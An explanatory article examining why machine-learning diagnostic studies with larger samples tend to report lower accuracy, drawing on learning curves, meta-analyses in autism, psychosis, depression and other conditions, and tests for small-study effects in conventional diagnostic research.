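# Why machine-learning diagnostic studies with larger samples report lower accuracy

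## What is being measured, and why is a fall in accuracy surprising?

In a machine-learning diagnostic study, researchers train a computer program to distinguish people who have a disease from people who do not, using measurements such as brain scans or speech recordings, and report how often the program is right. Psychiatry and neurology have adopted the method partly because they often lack laboratory tests, so doctors diagnose conditions such as autism, depression and schizophrenia from behaviour and from what patients tell them. Reviewers who compare many such studies find that the larger ones tend to report lower accuracy. Given how these programs learn, we would expect the reverse, and following a single study from start to finish helps show why.

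### One study, step by step

Suppose a team recruits 100 people, 50 with autism and 50 without, and scans each person's brain at rest with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The team then turns each scan into a list of numbers, called features. Abraham, Milham and colleagues (2016), in *Deriving reproducible biomarkers from multi-site resting-state data*, divided the brain into 84 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 3,486 numbers per person. Other teams use anatomical features, such as the thickness of the cortex or the volume of deeper structures.

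The team then trains a learning algorithm on the rows and their diagnoses, and the algorithm searches for a rule that connects the two. A linear rule, the simplest kind, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the person as a patient if the total passes a threshold. The support vector machine, a common choice in this field, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

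A linear rule with 3,486 adjustable weights can usually classify the 100 people it was trained on perfectly, even if their scans contain no information about autism. Because of this overfitting, performance on the training set is no evidence that the rule can detect autism. So the team needs a test set of people left out of training, such as by training on 70 people and testing on the other 30.

This wastes data that take a long time to collect. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, estimate that each autistic adult in their own experiments required 1.5 to 4 hours of an experimenter's time and 3.5 to 6 hours of the participant's. Most teams therefore use cross-validation, which uses every person for both training and testing. In ten-fold cross-validation, the team divides its 100 people into ten groups of ten, trains on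 nine groups, tests on the tenth, and rotates until each person has been tested once. The reported accuracy is the average over ten models, each trained on 90 people. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains 100 models, each on 99 people, and tests each model on the person left out. When the data come from several hospitals, a team can also leave out a whole hospital at a time, as Abraham and colleagues did, which comes closer to showing how the model would perform at a new clinic.

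However, a team usually tries more than one kind of model, selecting the most promising of the thousands of features and testing various algorithm settings. If it makes these choices using data from all 100 people before running ten-fold cross-validation, each person's data has already influenced the model that will classify them. Nested cross-validation prevents this by repeating every choice within each round, using only data from the 90 training people.

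Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. For one of their algorithms, Vabalas and colleagues compared 49 combinations of two settings and scored each by ten-fold cross-validation. Repeating this in each of ten outer rounds takes 49 × 10 × 10 = 4,900 training runs for the tuning alone. Abraham and colleagues, who nested their tuning and also compared many ways of processing the scans, estimated that their total computation would take ten years on an eight-core computer. A computing grid reduced this to two months.

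### Accuracy and its relatives

Suppose the imaginary team's model correctly classifies 35 of the 50 patients and 40 of the 50 controls. Its accuracy is 75%. Its sensitivity, the share of patients it identifies, is 70%, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 80%. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. A model that cleared 48 controls and identified only 27 patients would also be 75% accurate, but it would be a much worse screening tool.

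Accuracy also depends on the mix of people in the sample. A program that calls everybody healthy scores 50% when the sample is split evenly between patients and controls, but 90% when there are 90 controls and 10 patients. Chance accuracy therefore differs between studies. Abraham and colleagues, who had somewhat more controls than patients, put chance at 53.7% and reported an accuracy of 66.8%. Some researchers prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which gives a program that calls everybody healthy 50% whatever the mix.

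Most models produce a score for each person, and researchers choose a threshold above which a score counts as a diagnosis. A lower threshold detects more patients but also gives more false positives. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the model's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

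A model with an AUC of 0.80 can be right much less than 80% of the time. Traut, Heuer and colleagues ran a public competition to predict autism from brain scans (*Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*) and combined the ten best entries into one model with an AUC of 0.80. At a lenient threshold, the model correctly identified 89% of the autistic people but mislabelled half of the controls. At a strict threshold, it mislabelled only 3% of the controls but identified just 25% of the autistic people. In a study with equal numbers of autistic people and controls, its accuracy would be about 69% at the lenient threshold and 61% at the strict one.

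### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how well one algorithm should perform, on average, as it is trained on more people from one population. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) define it by training the algorithm on n people drawn at random from the population and measuring the resulting model's error on the whole population. Because one draw may be lucky or unlucky, they average the error over all possible draws of n people, then plot that average against n. In symbols, the curve is the expected value of R(A(Sₙ)), where Sₙ is a random training set of n people, A is the algorithm and R is the error rate. Accuracy is one minus the error rate. Here n counts only the people used for training.

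Researchers don't have data on the whole population, so they approximate how performance changes with sample size. For example, *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* draws ten random subsets of size n from one large dataset, computes a five-fold cross-validated AUC in each, averages the ten values, and repeats this for the next n. Viering and Loog add that the algorithm's settings need to be retuned at each n, because the best settings for 50 people may be poor for 5,000.

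The resulting curves usually climb steeply and then flatten, and a power law often describes them well:

y(n) = A + αn^β, with α and β both negative.

Here y(n) is the accuracy after training on n people, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as n grows without limit. The term αn^β is the shortfall from that ceiling: α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, use A = 0.78, α = −1.24 and β = −0.76 in one of their simulations. Those values give:

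| Training people (n) | n^−0.76 | Shortfall (1.24 × n^−0.76) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1026 | 12.7 points | 65.3% |
| 100 | 0.0302 | 3.7 points | 74.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0052 | 0.7 points | 77.3% |

Each tenfold increase in n cuts the shortfall to about 17% of its earlier size. Adding one more person raises accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point at n = 50, and by about 1/200 of that at n = 1,000.

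Medical researchers use this regularity for planning. *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* describes a method for forecasting accuracy at larger sample sizes by fitting the power law to the first few points of a curve. The chest X-ray experiments in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) showed that the slope at about 50 training examples strongly correlates with the AUC at which a model levels off. The exact formula is open to dispute. Viering and Loog cite a comparison on 121 datasets in which an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and the power law in 13. But both curves rise and level off, so accuracy should increase with sample size under either formula.

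More data need not make a model worse. A team with data from 1,000 people can always discard 900 of them at random and train on the rest, so it can do at least as well on average as a team with data from 100 people in the same population. Actual algorithms don't choose how much data to use in this way, and some perform worse with more. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for more than twenty algorithms on 72 carefully chosen datasets and found that 11% of the curves got significantly worse at some point as the training set grew.

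A few algorithms produced most of the irregular curves. About 38% of the curves for linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, were irregular, against about 5% for logistic regression and 6% for the linear support vector machine. The statistical test alone could produce up to 5% false alarms. Linear discriminant analysis does worst when the number of people in the training set roughly equals the number of features, and it recovers beyond that point. The data were tables, not brain scans, so these percentages may not carry over to brain imaging. Still, the position of the bump depends on the algorithm and the number of features, so it is unlikely to explain a steady decline across studies that differ in both.

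Learning curves from brain imaging mostly show accuracy rising with the size of the training set, as theory predicts. Abraham and colleagues, working with 871 people, found that accuracy rose steadily and had not levelled off at 690 training subjects. In the competition that Traut and colleagues ran, the AUC was still rising when models trained on the full public dataset of 1,150 people, and the organisers projected that it would reach 0.83 with 10,000. *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018) also reports that balanced accuracy rose with the number of training subjects.

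For depression, by contrast, the learning curve was nearly flat. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) trained models on 4 to 150 people, tested them on a constant 300, and found that almost any training set was large enough to reach the best accuracy, although very low accuracies were more likely with smaller training sets. Inflated accuracies appeared when the test set was made smaller. With 20 test people, a model had a 30% chance of scoring 70% or higher, while the mean accuracy on the full 268 people was 61%. A larger published study usually has more people for both training and testing, but the learning curve shows only the effect of training on more people.

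### Why a plot of many studies is something else

A meta-analysis combines or compares the results of all the papers found in a literature search on one question. Many meta-analyses of diagnostic models include a scatter plot of reported accuracy against sample size, with one dot per study. A learning curve has the same axes, but only the number of people in the training set changes along it. The studies in the scatter plot also differ in team, dataset, algorithm, validation method and patients.

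Vabalas and colleagues' survey of autism research plots 55 results, half of them from studies with 80 people or fewer. The studies use brain scans, eye tracking, body movement and blood chemistry, and accuracy falls as sample size grows. Two depression studies in *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* show how much results plotted close together can differ. One team reported 92% from scans taken during a task, but it had included the test participants when choosing its features. The other reported 73% from the unreduced scans of 50 people. In that review, accuracy falls with sample size when all disorders are pooled, but the schizophrenia studies alone show no trend.

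Accuracy can fall with sample size across studies even when every team's own learning curve rises. Suppose three teams have learning curves with the α and β above but different ceilings. The first studies 40 people and has a ceiling of 90%, the second studies 200 with a ceiling of 80%, and the third studies 1,000 with a ceiling of 70%. If each trains on everyone and measures its accuracy honestly, they publish 82.5%, 77.8% and 69.3%. Each team would still gain accuracy from more participants of the kind it already has. This example doesn't explain why a larger study should have a lower ceiling.

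Even when one team uses one dataset, a larger sample can mean a different population. Abraham and colleagues got 69.7% accuracy on scanning sites held out of training when they included only right-handed boys and young men aged 9 to 18, a sample of 420 people. With right-handed males of every age, a sample of 639, they got 65.1%. The difference is smaller than the spread between their test rounds, so it may be noise. Even if it is real, the two results are not points on the same learning curve, because the larger sample also covers a wider age range.

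The fall in accuracy across published studies is surprising because, within a single dataset, accuracy rises or holds level as the sample grows. Saidi and colleagues, who treat a whole field as if it had a single learning curve, attribute the fall to overfitting and publication bias. There are three main candidate explanations. The first is that the results of small studies vary widely by chance, and the high ones are more likely to be published. The second is that small studies overfit or leak information about the test participants into the model, which inflates its measured accuracy. The third, which *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* works out for schizophrenia, is that larger studies include more varied patients, whose disease is harder to recognise by any single rule.

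## How strong is the negative association, and where does it appear?

Early surveys of brain imaging studies plotted the fall in accuracy with sample size but published no statistic for it. One of them, by Arbabshirani and colleagues, covered about 200 studies that used scans to separate patients from healthy people. Half of the studies had 88 participants or fewer, and the smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. Vabalas and colleagues, describing this survey, note that the pattern appeared in schizophrenia, depression, autism, ADHD, Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment (a loss of memory or thinking that can precede dementia).

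*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) combined that survey with three other reviews and 100 papers on decoding, in which a program guesses from a scan what a person is seeing or doing. The 642 studies had a median sample size of 89. In the reviews, studies with small samples typically reported higher accuracy than studies with large ones. Accuracy did not fall with sample size among the depression studies, but none of them was large.

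Part of the total of 642 has little to do with diagnosis, because in decoding research a "sample" can be one of many trials from the same person. The reviews also cover many of the same diseases and probably share papers. Arbabshirani's survey is one of the four, so Varoquaux's plots partly cover the same studies again.

### The size of the correlation

Later surveys measured the pattern with the correlation coefficient r, which ranges from −1, when accuracy falls along a straight line as sample size grows, to 1, when it rises along one. An r of 0 means there is no linear trend. The square of r is the share of the variation in accuracy associated with sample size.

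Neuhaus and Popescu calculated the correlation (r) between sample size and balanced accuracy for three disorders. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* reports their results, based on 5,563 observations for schizophrenia, 2,042 for depression and 8,084 for ADHD. Vabalas and colleagues did the same for autism. In *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019) looked at studies that used structural MRI, which records the brain's anatomy, and separated people with established schizophrenia from those in their first psychotic episode.

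| Diagnosis | Data | Survey | r | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | All types | Vabalas and colleagues | −0.70 | 49% |
| Autism | Brain imaging | Vabalas and colleagues | −0.64 | 41% |
| First-episode psychosis | Structural MRI | Vieira and colleagues | −0.59 | 35% |
| ADHD | Brain imaging | Neuhaus and Popescu | −0.43 | 18% |
| Established schizophrenia | Structural MRI | Vieira and colleagues | −0.41 | 17% |
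| Schizophrenia | Brain imaging | Neuhaus and Popescu | −0.34 | 12% |
| Depression | Brain imaging | Neuhaus and Popescu | −0.32 | 10% |

All seven associations are negative, but outside autism and first-episode psychosis, sample size accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Most of the differences in accuracy among schizophrenia studies must therefore come from something else.

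The autism result is the best documented. Vabalas and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2019 and kept the 55 studies that sorted people into two groups and reported accuracy. A few of these were far larger than the rest, so they used the logarithm of sample size, which treats an increase from 50 to 100 people the same as one from 500 to 1,000. This choice made little difference; a correlation based only on the studies' rank order was −0.67.

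The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.81 to −0.53 across all 55 studies and about −0.79 to −0.41 across the 41 brain-imaging studies. Vabalas and colleagues also report separate correlations for the five motion-tracking studies (r = −0.61) and the nine that used other data, such as blood chemistry or eye movements (r = −0.90). Five studies are too few to establish an association, since their interval runs from −0.97 to +0.59. The nine other studies make it unlikely that the autism pattern is specific to brain imaging.

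The correlations in the table measure how tightly the studies cluster around a line, not how steeply the line falls. The same correlation could come from a line that drops by 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in sample size or by 20, so the table doesn't show that accuracy falls twice as steeply in autism as in depression. Correlations also tend to be stronger when the studies span a wider range of sizes, and the surveys differ in which measure of accuracy they used.

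### Psychosis, and a test with new data

Vieira and colleagues calculated the first-episode correlation of −0.59 after removing a study by Xiao and colleagues, which they considered a clear outlier. This study had an accuracy of 85%, and Vieira and colleagues list it elsewhere among the recent studies with larger samples. A large study with high accuracy tends to weaken a negative correlation. Removing it may be reasonable, but with so few first-episode studies, including it could change the coefficient considerably.

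Vieira and colleagues then ran their own analysis on scans from 956 people at five sites in China, England, Spain and the Netherlands. The sites contributed between 142 and 222 people each, far more than most earlier studies, and about half were in their first episode. The researchers expected accuracies of 70% to 80%. They gave four algorithms, from a simple nearest-neighbour rule to a deep neural network, each of three descriptions of the brain: the volume and thickness of predefined regions, the amount of grey matter at each point, and the thickness of the cortex at each point. They tested every combination with nested cross-validation.

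The researchers tested four algorithms on three descriptions of the data at each of five sites, which gave 60 results. Only two reached a balanced accuracy of 70%. Both came from the neural network using regional volumes and thickness, one at Chengdu and the other in one of the two Santander samples. Even the best model for a given site and description often scored around 60%. The Chengdu model scored between 50% and 61% at the other four sites, and the Santander model scored between 49% and 55%.

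Vieira and colleagues point out that reporting only the 70.5% from Chengdu, which is in line with the earlier literature, would have given a distorted picture of their results.

These results follow the general pattern of lower accuracy in larger samples when compared with the earlier, mostly smaller studies. Across the five sites, however, accuracy did not fall as sample size rose, and the smallest sample, from London, generally had the worst results. Vieira and colleagues think their five samples may have been too similar in size to show a trend, which seems right, as the largest was only about one and a half times the size of the smallest. Their study also differed from earlier ones in more than size, since it kept its test data strictly separate and published every result.

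### Speech, and a second look at depression

The negative association also appears in speech research. Programs extract hundreds or thousands of features from a recording of someone talking, such as the length of pauses or the variety of words, and use them to try to detect cognitive decline. The databases often hold only tens or hundreds of patients. In *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021) took 51 classifiers from two systematic reviews and plotted accuracy against the total number of patients and controls.

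Some of the classifiers separated healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease, and others separated healthy people from those with other forms of cognitive impairment. Accuracy fell as sample size increased in each set and in the two combined. The article plots this relationship but gives no coefficient, so it supports the direction of the association but not its strength. The pattern is hard to attribute to the way MRI scanners work, because these classifiers used microphone recordings.

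The correlations don't show how large the drop is, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) estimate it for depression in *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*. They pooled 31 studies that used functional MRI scans of people at rest. Sensitivity was 71% and specificity 72% in the four studies they counted as having more than 100 patients, compared with 81% and 79% in the 26 with fewer. With equal numbers of patients and controls, accuracy would be about 72% in the larger studies and 80% in the smaller ones. Sample size here counts only patients.

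Eight points is a large gap, but the two groups of studies differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues say they compared patients with similar symptoms, but their table of studies does not support this. It lists six studies with more than 100 patients, not four. Three of the six report an average score on a standard scale of depressive symptoms, and all three averages fall in the range that Chen and colleagues call mild.

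Among the smaller studies, sensitivity was 52% and specificity 62% in those with mildly ill patients, compared with 89% and 82% in those with severely ill patients. This difference is about three times as large as the one between small and large studies, so part of the apparent effect of sample size could be due to larger studies recruiting milder patients.

The larger studies also validated their models differently. Five of the six used seven-fold or ten-fold cross-validation, while more than half of the smaller ones used leave-one-out. Chen and colleagues found that the validation method was related to the accuracy a study reported.

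### Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia: a mixed picture

The evidence for Alzheimer's disease is less clear. Teng, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, reviewed 55 papers from 2020 to early 2023 on Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, autism, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia. They report that accuracy falls as samples grow for schizophrenia, and for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment combined. They do not report a trend for autism or Parkinson's disease, and they give no coefficients.

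For the narrower task of separating people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, their table includes results from twelve papers. Accuracy averaged about 93% in the six smallest samples (60 to 131 people) and just over 95% in the six largest (200 to 298 people). Twelve results can't establish a rise, and 298 people is not a large sample by the standards of other fields, but there is no sign that accuracy falls as samples get larger.

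The decline that Teng and colleagues saw must then come largely from the other comparisons in their plot, many of which are harder. A harder comparison can also have a larger sample. Wang and colleagues, whose paper is in the table, report 90.3% accuracy for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, using 253 participants, and 60.7% for sorting all 563 participants into four groups (healthy, early impairment, late impairment and Alzheimer's disease). Guessing would score about 25% on the four-group task, so 60.7% is a respectable result.

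If a reviewer plotted both results together, accuracy would seem to drop by 30 points as the sample doubled. This would happen because distinguishing more kinds of patient is harder and takes more people, not because of chance or overfitting.

The schizophrenia trend in the same review rests on five papers. The largest, with 386 people, reported 72% accuracy, which fits the pattern. But the next largest, with 345, reported 88%, the highest of the five, and the smallest, with 97, reported 73%. These results show no clear trend. The review of deep-learning studies also found no trend for schizophrenia, while Neuhaus and Popescu found a moderate negative correlation, as did Vieira and colleagues. The association in schizophrenia seems to be negative in the larger surveys, fairly weak, and easy to miss in a review of only a few papers.

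### Tuberculosis, breast cancer and heart disease

Some more recent meta-analyses from other parts of medicine divide their studies by sample size. Their results conflict, and each includes only a few studies.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of programs that analysed recorded coughs. In a meta-regression, which tests whether a feature of the studies (here, sample size) predicts their results, studies with samples of up to 1,000 did better than larger ones. In the smaller studies, the odds that the program recognised a person with tuberculosis were about twice as high, and the odds of a false alarm for somebody without it were about 60% lower.

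Yet the same article reports higher sensitivity and specificity in the larger studies. When Sahoo and colleagues pooled the two groups separately, sensitivity was 90% in the smaller studies and 93% in the larger ones, and specificity was 88% and 92%. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the two measures and is higher for better tests, was 117 for the smaller studies and 34 for the larger ones. A sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92% would normally correspond to an odds ratio of about 150. Different ways of pooling can produce some disagreement, but here the odds ratio favors the smaller studies even though both sensitivity and specificity were higher in the larger ones.

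Sahoo and colleagues describe the dividing line between smaller and larger studies as 1,000 participants, but only one of the four "larger" studies had that many. Two of the others had 71 and 74 people, who together supplied thousands of coughs, while one of the "smaller" studies had 356 people. They seem to have applied the threshold to recordings instead. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of having more patients, since 6,476 coughs from 71 people contain much less information about how the disease varies from person to person than the same number of coughs from 6,476 people.

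Accuracy also varied by region. Studies from Asia had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 92%, against 87% and 84% for studies from elsewhere. Two of the three small-sample studies came from Asia, while only one of the four large-sample studies was entirely Asian. With only seven studies, it is not possible to tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from region or sample size.

Studies of breast cancer ultrasound show no clear association between sample size and accuracy. *The value of artificial intelligence in ultrasound imaging for predicting molecular subtypes* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies of programs that predict a tumour's biological subtype, which helps doctors choose a treatment. All of the patients had cancer, so the programs had to distinguish between subtypes rather than detect the disease.

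| Sample size | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 5 | 84% | 88% |
| 100 to 400 | 7 | 86% | 78% |
| Over 400 | 4 | 94% | 81% |

Sensitivity rises with sample size, while specificity falls and then recovers a little. The average of the two is 86% in the smallest studies, 82% in the middle group and about 88% in the largest. Cheng and colleagues also ran a meta-regression on algorithm type and the logarithm of sample size, and found no significant effect of sample size (p = 0.466). Algorithm type alone accounted for about half of the variation between studies, and adding sample size did not improve the model.

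This is the best of the counterexamples, but it has weaknesses. With only 16 studies, the analysis can detect only a strong effect and could easily miss a correlation of the size found in depression. The table of studies also lists three of the 16 results as coming from the training set.

A review of heart disease studies found a similar result but gave less detail. *The Machine Learning Models in Major Cardiovascular Adverse Events Prediction* (Ma, Li and Wu, 2025) covered ten studies that used CT scans of the heart's arteries to identify patients at risk of events such as heart attacks. It found no significant relation between accuracy and sample size, publication year or type of algorithm. But a relation is hard to detect in only ten studies, and the review made it harder by excluding models that performed worse than guessing, which narrowed the range of results.

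Finding no significant association in ten or sixteen studies is weak evidence that a field is free of the pattern, but it does show that the association is not strong and universal enough to appear in every set of studies. The breast cancer and heart studies also involve a different task from the psychiatric ones, since a tumour or a narrowed artery is visible on the image. It is unclear whether this explains the difference in results, because the association also appears outside psychiatry in the tuberculosis and speech studies.

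Some reviewers now assume the pattern holds. In *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, Walle and Bargshady (2026) reviewed 25 studies with 22 to 15,883 participants and warned readers to distrust high accuracies from small samples. They did not calculate whether the small ADHD studies in their review reported higher accuracy. They support the warning mainly with research on schizophrenia and depression.

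### What the correlations cannot show

Many of the 55 studies are not separate pieces of evidence, though a correlation across them treats them as if they were. In Teng and colleagues' review, about four in five papers used public data, including 28 of the 31 on Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment and all 13 on autism. Two studies in the review's table, by Wang and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, drew on the same database and had exactly the same number of people in each of four groups, so they almost certainly used the same 563 people. The two studies reported accuracies of 90.3% and 92.8% for separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and 60.7% and 61.7% for sorting people into all four groups. On a scatter plot, they would look like two studies that independently confirmed each other.

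Shared data are also a problem among studies with large samples. Nine of the autism papers used between 609 and 1,112 people from the same archive, ABIDE, which pools scans from many centres, and reported accuracies from 68% to 99%. The patients overlap heavily and the samples are similar in size, so most of that 30-point spread must come from what the researchers did with the data. The evidence on accuracy at a sample size of 1,000 comes, in effect, from one dataset.

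Large studies are rare. The median sample size was 89 in Varoquaux's pool and 80 in the autism survey. The slope of the fitted line therefore depends heavily on a few large studies, and adding or removing one can change it, as the outlier in first-episode psychosis suggests. With so few large studies, these surveys can't show whether accuracy levels off or keeps falling beyond a few hundred people.

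Including several results from one paper can also distort the picture. Sahoo and colleagues took 21 sets of results from seven tuberculosis studies, Ma and colleagues took 25 models evaluated on test data from ten heart studies, and Berisha and colleagues counted classifiers rather than papers. When a team tries six algorithms on the same 60 patients, the same chance features of that sample affect all six accuracies, so a method that treats them as independent will overstate how much is known. Taking only the best result from each paper avoids the duplication but makes the studies look better than they were.

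In Vieira and colleagues' survey of psychosis studies, reported accuracy also fell over time. Most accuracies up to 2015 lay between 70% and 100%, but from 2016 they ranged from chance level to 85%. Over the same period samples grew, and more teams combined data from several centres, compared several algorithms or tested their models on independent data. The coefficients of −0.41 and −0.59 therefore do not distinguish a decline with sample size from a decline over time.

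Vabalas and colleagues plotted the autism studies separately for each year and found a negative relation between sample size and accuracy in every plot. This counts against the idea that the whole association comes from old, small studies with poor methods. The check is rough, though, because splitting 55 studies by year leaves only a few points in each plot.

Vabalas and colleagues interpret their correlation as a sign that models trained on small samples tend to produce overoptimistic results. The correlation is consistent with that interpretation, but it would look the same if small studies had recruited more clear-cut patients, as the symptom scores in the depression data suggest may sometimes happen. In that case, the small studies' accuracies would be correct for the people they tested.

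## Do diagnostic tests without machine learning show the same pattern?

Most diagnostic tests involve no machine learning. For example, a laboratory compares the level of a blood protein with a cut-off, or a radiologist reads a scan. These tests leave much less room for overfitting because they don't involve fitting thousands of weights, although a team may still pick the cut-off that happens to work best in its own data. If small studies of these tests also reported higher accuracy than large ones, overfitting could not be the only cause of the negative association between sample size and accuracy in machine learning.

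Two large surveys looked for the pattern in conventional tests and reached opposite conclusions. *Small-study effects and time trends in diagnostic test accuracy meta-analyses* (van Enst, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2015) found no fall in accuracy with sample size. *Small Study Effects in Diagnostic Imaging Accuracy* (Lu, Phua and colleagues, 2022) found that less precise studies report much better results. The disagreement probably comes largely from how each team measured study size.

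### The diagnostic odds ratio and the funnel plot

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), which Sahoo and colleagues reported for the tuberculosis studies, divides the odds of a positive result in people with the disease by the odds of a positive result in people without it:

DOR = (true positives × true negatives) / (false negatives × false positives).

The DOR is 1 for a useless test and has no upper limit. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, a DOR of 38 corresponds to about 86% accuracy and a DOR of 231 to about 94%.

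Two models with the same accuracy can have different DORs. The imaginary autism model that identified 35 of 50 patients and cleared 40 of 50 controls has a DOR of (35 × 40) / (15 × 10) = 9.3. The model that identified 27 patients and cleared 48 controls has a DOR of 28, although both classify 75 of 100 people correctly.

To look for small-study effects, reviewers draw a funnel plot, with one dot per study. One axis shows the natural logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), and the other shows the study's size or precision. If the studies differ only by chance, small ones scatter widely around the average and large ones lie close to it, so the dots form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies tend to report higher accuracy, the wide end of the funnel shifts toward higher DORs.

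### Why the usual tests raise false alarms

Egger's and Begg's tests for a lopsided funnel come from research on treatments. Egger's test fits a line to the studies' effects against their standard errors, which measure how much each result would vary by chance. Begg's test checks whether the ranking of the effects matches the ranking of their variances. Both work acceptably when effects are small, as they usually are for treatments, but the DOR of a good diagnostic test is large.

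The standard error of the log DOR is

√(1/TP + 1/FN + 1/FP + 1/TN),

where the letters stand for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. The smallest of the four numbers dominates the sum. An accurate test makes few errors, so its false negatives and false positives are few and its standard error is large, whatever the size of the study.

Suppose three teams study the same test, which has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Each recruits 40 patients and 40 controls, and luck gives them slightly different results:

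| Correct in each group | DOR | Log DOR | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 of 40 | 32 | 3.47 | 0.63 | 80 |
| 36 of 40 | 81 | 4.39 | 0.75 | 80 |
| 38 of 40 | 361 | 5.89 | 1.03 | 80 |

The team with the luckiest result has the largest standard error. On a funnel plot drawn against the standard error, its study looks like a small one with an inflated result, even though all three studies have the same sample size.

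Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005), in *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects*, analysed this problem and two related ones. A very strict or very lenient cut-off leaves few errors of one kind, which also raises the standard error. Diagnostic studies also often include far fewer sick people than healthy ones, so they are less precise than their total number of participants suggests.

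Their remedy was to replace the standard error with the effective sample size:

ESS = 4 × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with and without the disease. When the groups are equal, this is simply the total. A study of 200 people in which only 10 are ill has an effective sample size of 38. The Deeks test fits a line to the log DOR against 1/√ESS and gives studies with a larger effective sample size more weight. In the table above, all three studies have the same effective sample size, so the test finds no relation between size and result.

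Deeks and his co-authors checked the tests on simulated meta-analyses of 20 studies with no small-study effect, running 10,000 simulations for each set of conditions. At the 5% significance level, a sound test should falsely detect a small-study effect in 5% of them. With a DOR of 231 and only 5% of participants ill, Egger's test did so in 34%, Begg's in 16% and the Deeks test in 3.6%.

Real data showed a similar contrast. For 14 studies of ultrasound for detecting blood clots in the veins of people without symptoms, Egger's test gave P = 0.006 and the Deeks test gave P = 0.89. Two studies with very high DORs drove the Egger result. They had no false positives, which made their standard errors large even though their sample sizes were above the median.

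The conclusion of an older survey also depended on the choice of test. Song and colleagues, in *Asymmetric funnel plots and publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy* (2002), examined 28 meta-analyses and concluded that smaller studies reported greater accuracy in a large proportion of them. When Deeks and colleagues retested the same meta-analyses at the 10% level, Egger's test was significant in 12 and their own test in three, about as many as chance alone would produce.

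Reviewers continued to use the older tests. In *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2014), van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues found that 16 of 43 published Egger tests had detected a small-study effect, compared with one of 15 Deeks tests. When they ran both tests on the same 92 meta-analyses, the results agreed in 66% of cases, no more often than would be expected from two unrelated tests.

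### Two surveys with opposite results

In a 2015 survey, van Enst and colleagues examined 46 meta-analyses published over a few months in 2012. These covered 859 studies with a median of 87 participants, close to the medians in machine-learning surveys. Twenty-seven of the meta-analyses concerned imaging, 14 laboratory tests and five clinical examinations. The researchers estimated the relation between sample size and accuracy within each meta-analysis, then averaged the 46 slopes, so that differences between diseases would not be mistaken for an effect of sample size.

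The DOR was 1.01 times as high for every 100 additional participants (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.03), so if anything it rose with sample size. A few very large screening studies could flatten this slope, so comparing the largest third of studies in each meta-analysis with the smallest third is more informative. The DOR was 1.26 times as high in the largest third (0.96 to 1.64). Specificity did not change with size, and the odds of detecting a sick person rose by 11% per 100 additional patients, which was not statistically significant.

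In the imaging studies alone, those odds rose by 13% per 100 additional patients (P = 0.002). At that rate, a test with 80% sensitivity in one study would have about 82% in a study with 100 more patients. Laboratory tests showed no clear trend. The rise may occur because teams stop some studies early when results are poor but still publish them. It could also occur because some large studies use routine hospital records, and apparent accuracy can be higher when doctors haven't confirmed every diagnosis.

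Lu and colleagues analyzed 31 meta-analyses from leading imaging journals, each with at least ten studies, covering 668 studies and about 80,000 patients in total. They regressed the log DOR on its standard error and found a slope of 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.90). At that slope, a study with a standard error of 1 has three times the DOR of a study with a standard error of 0.5. The slope was similar for CT, MRI, PET and ultrasound. Yet 21 of the 26 meta-analyses that had formally tested for publication bias had found none. Lu and colleagues conclude that individual meta-analyses are too small to detect the problem.

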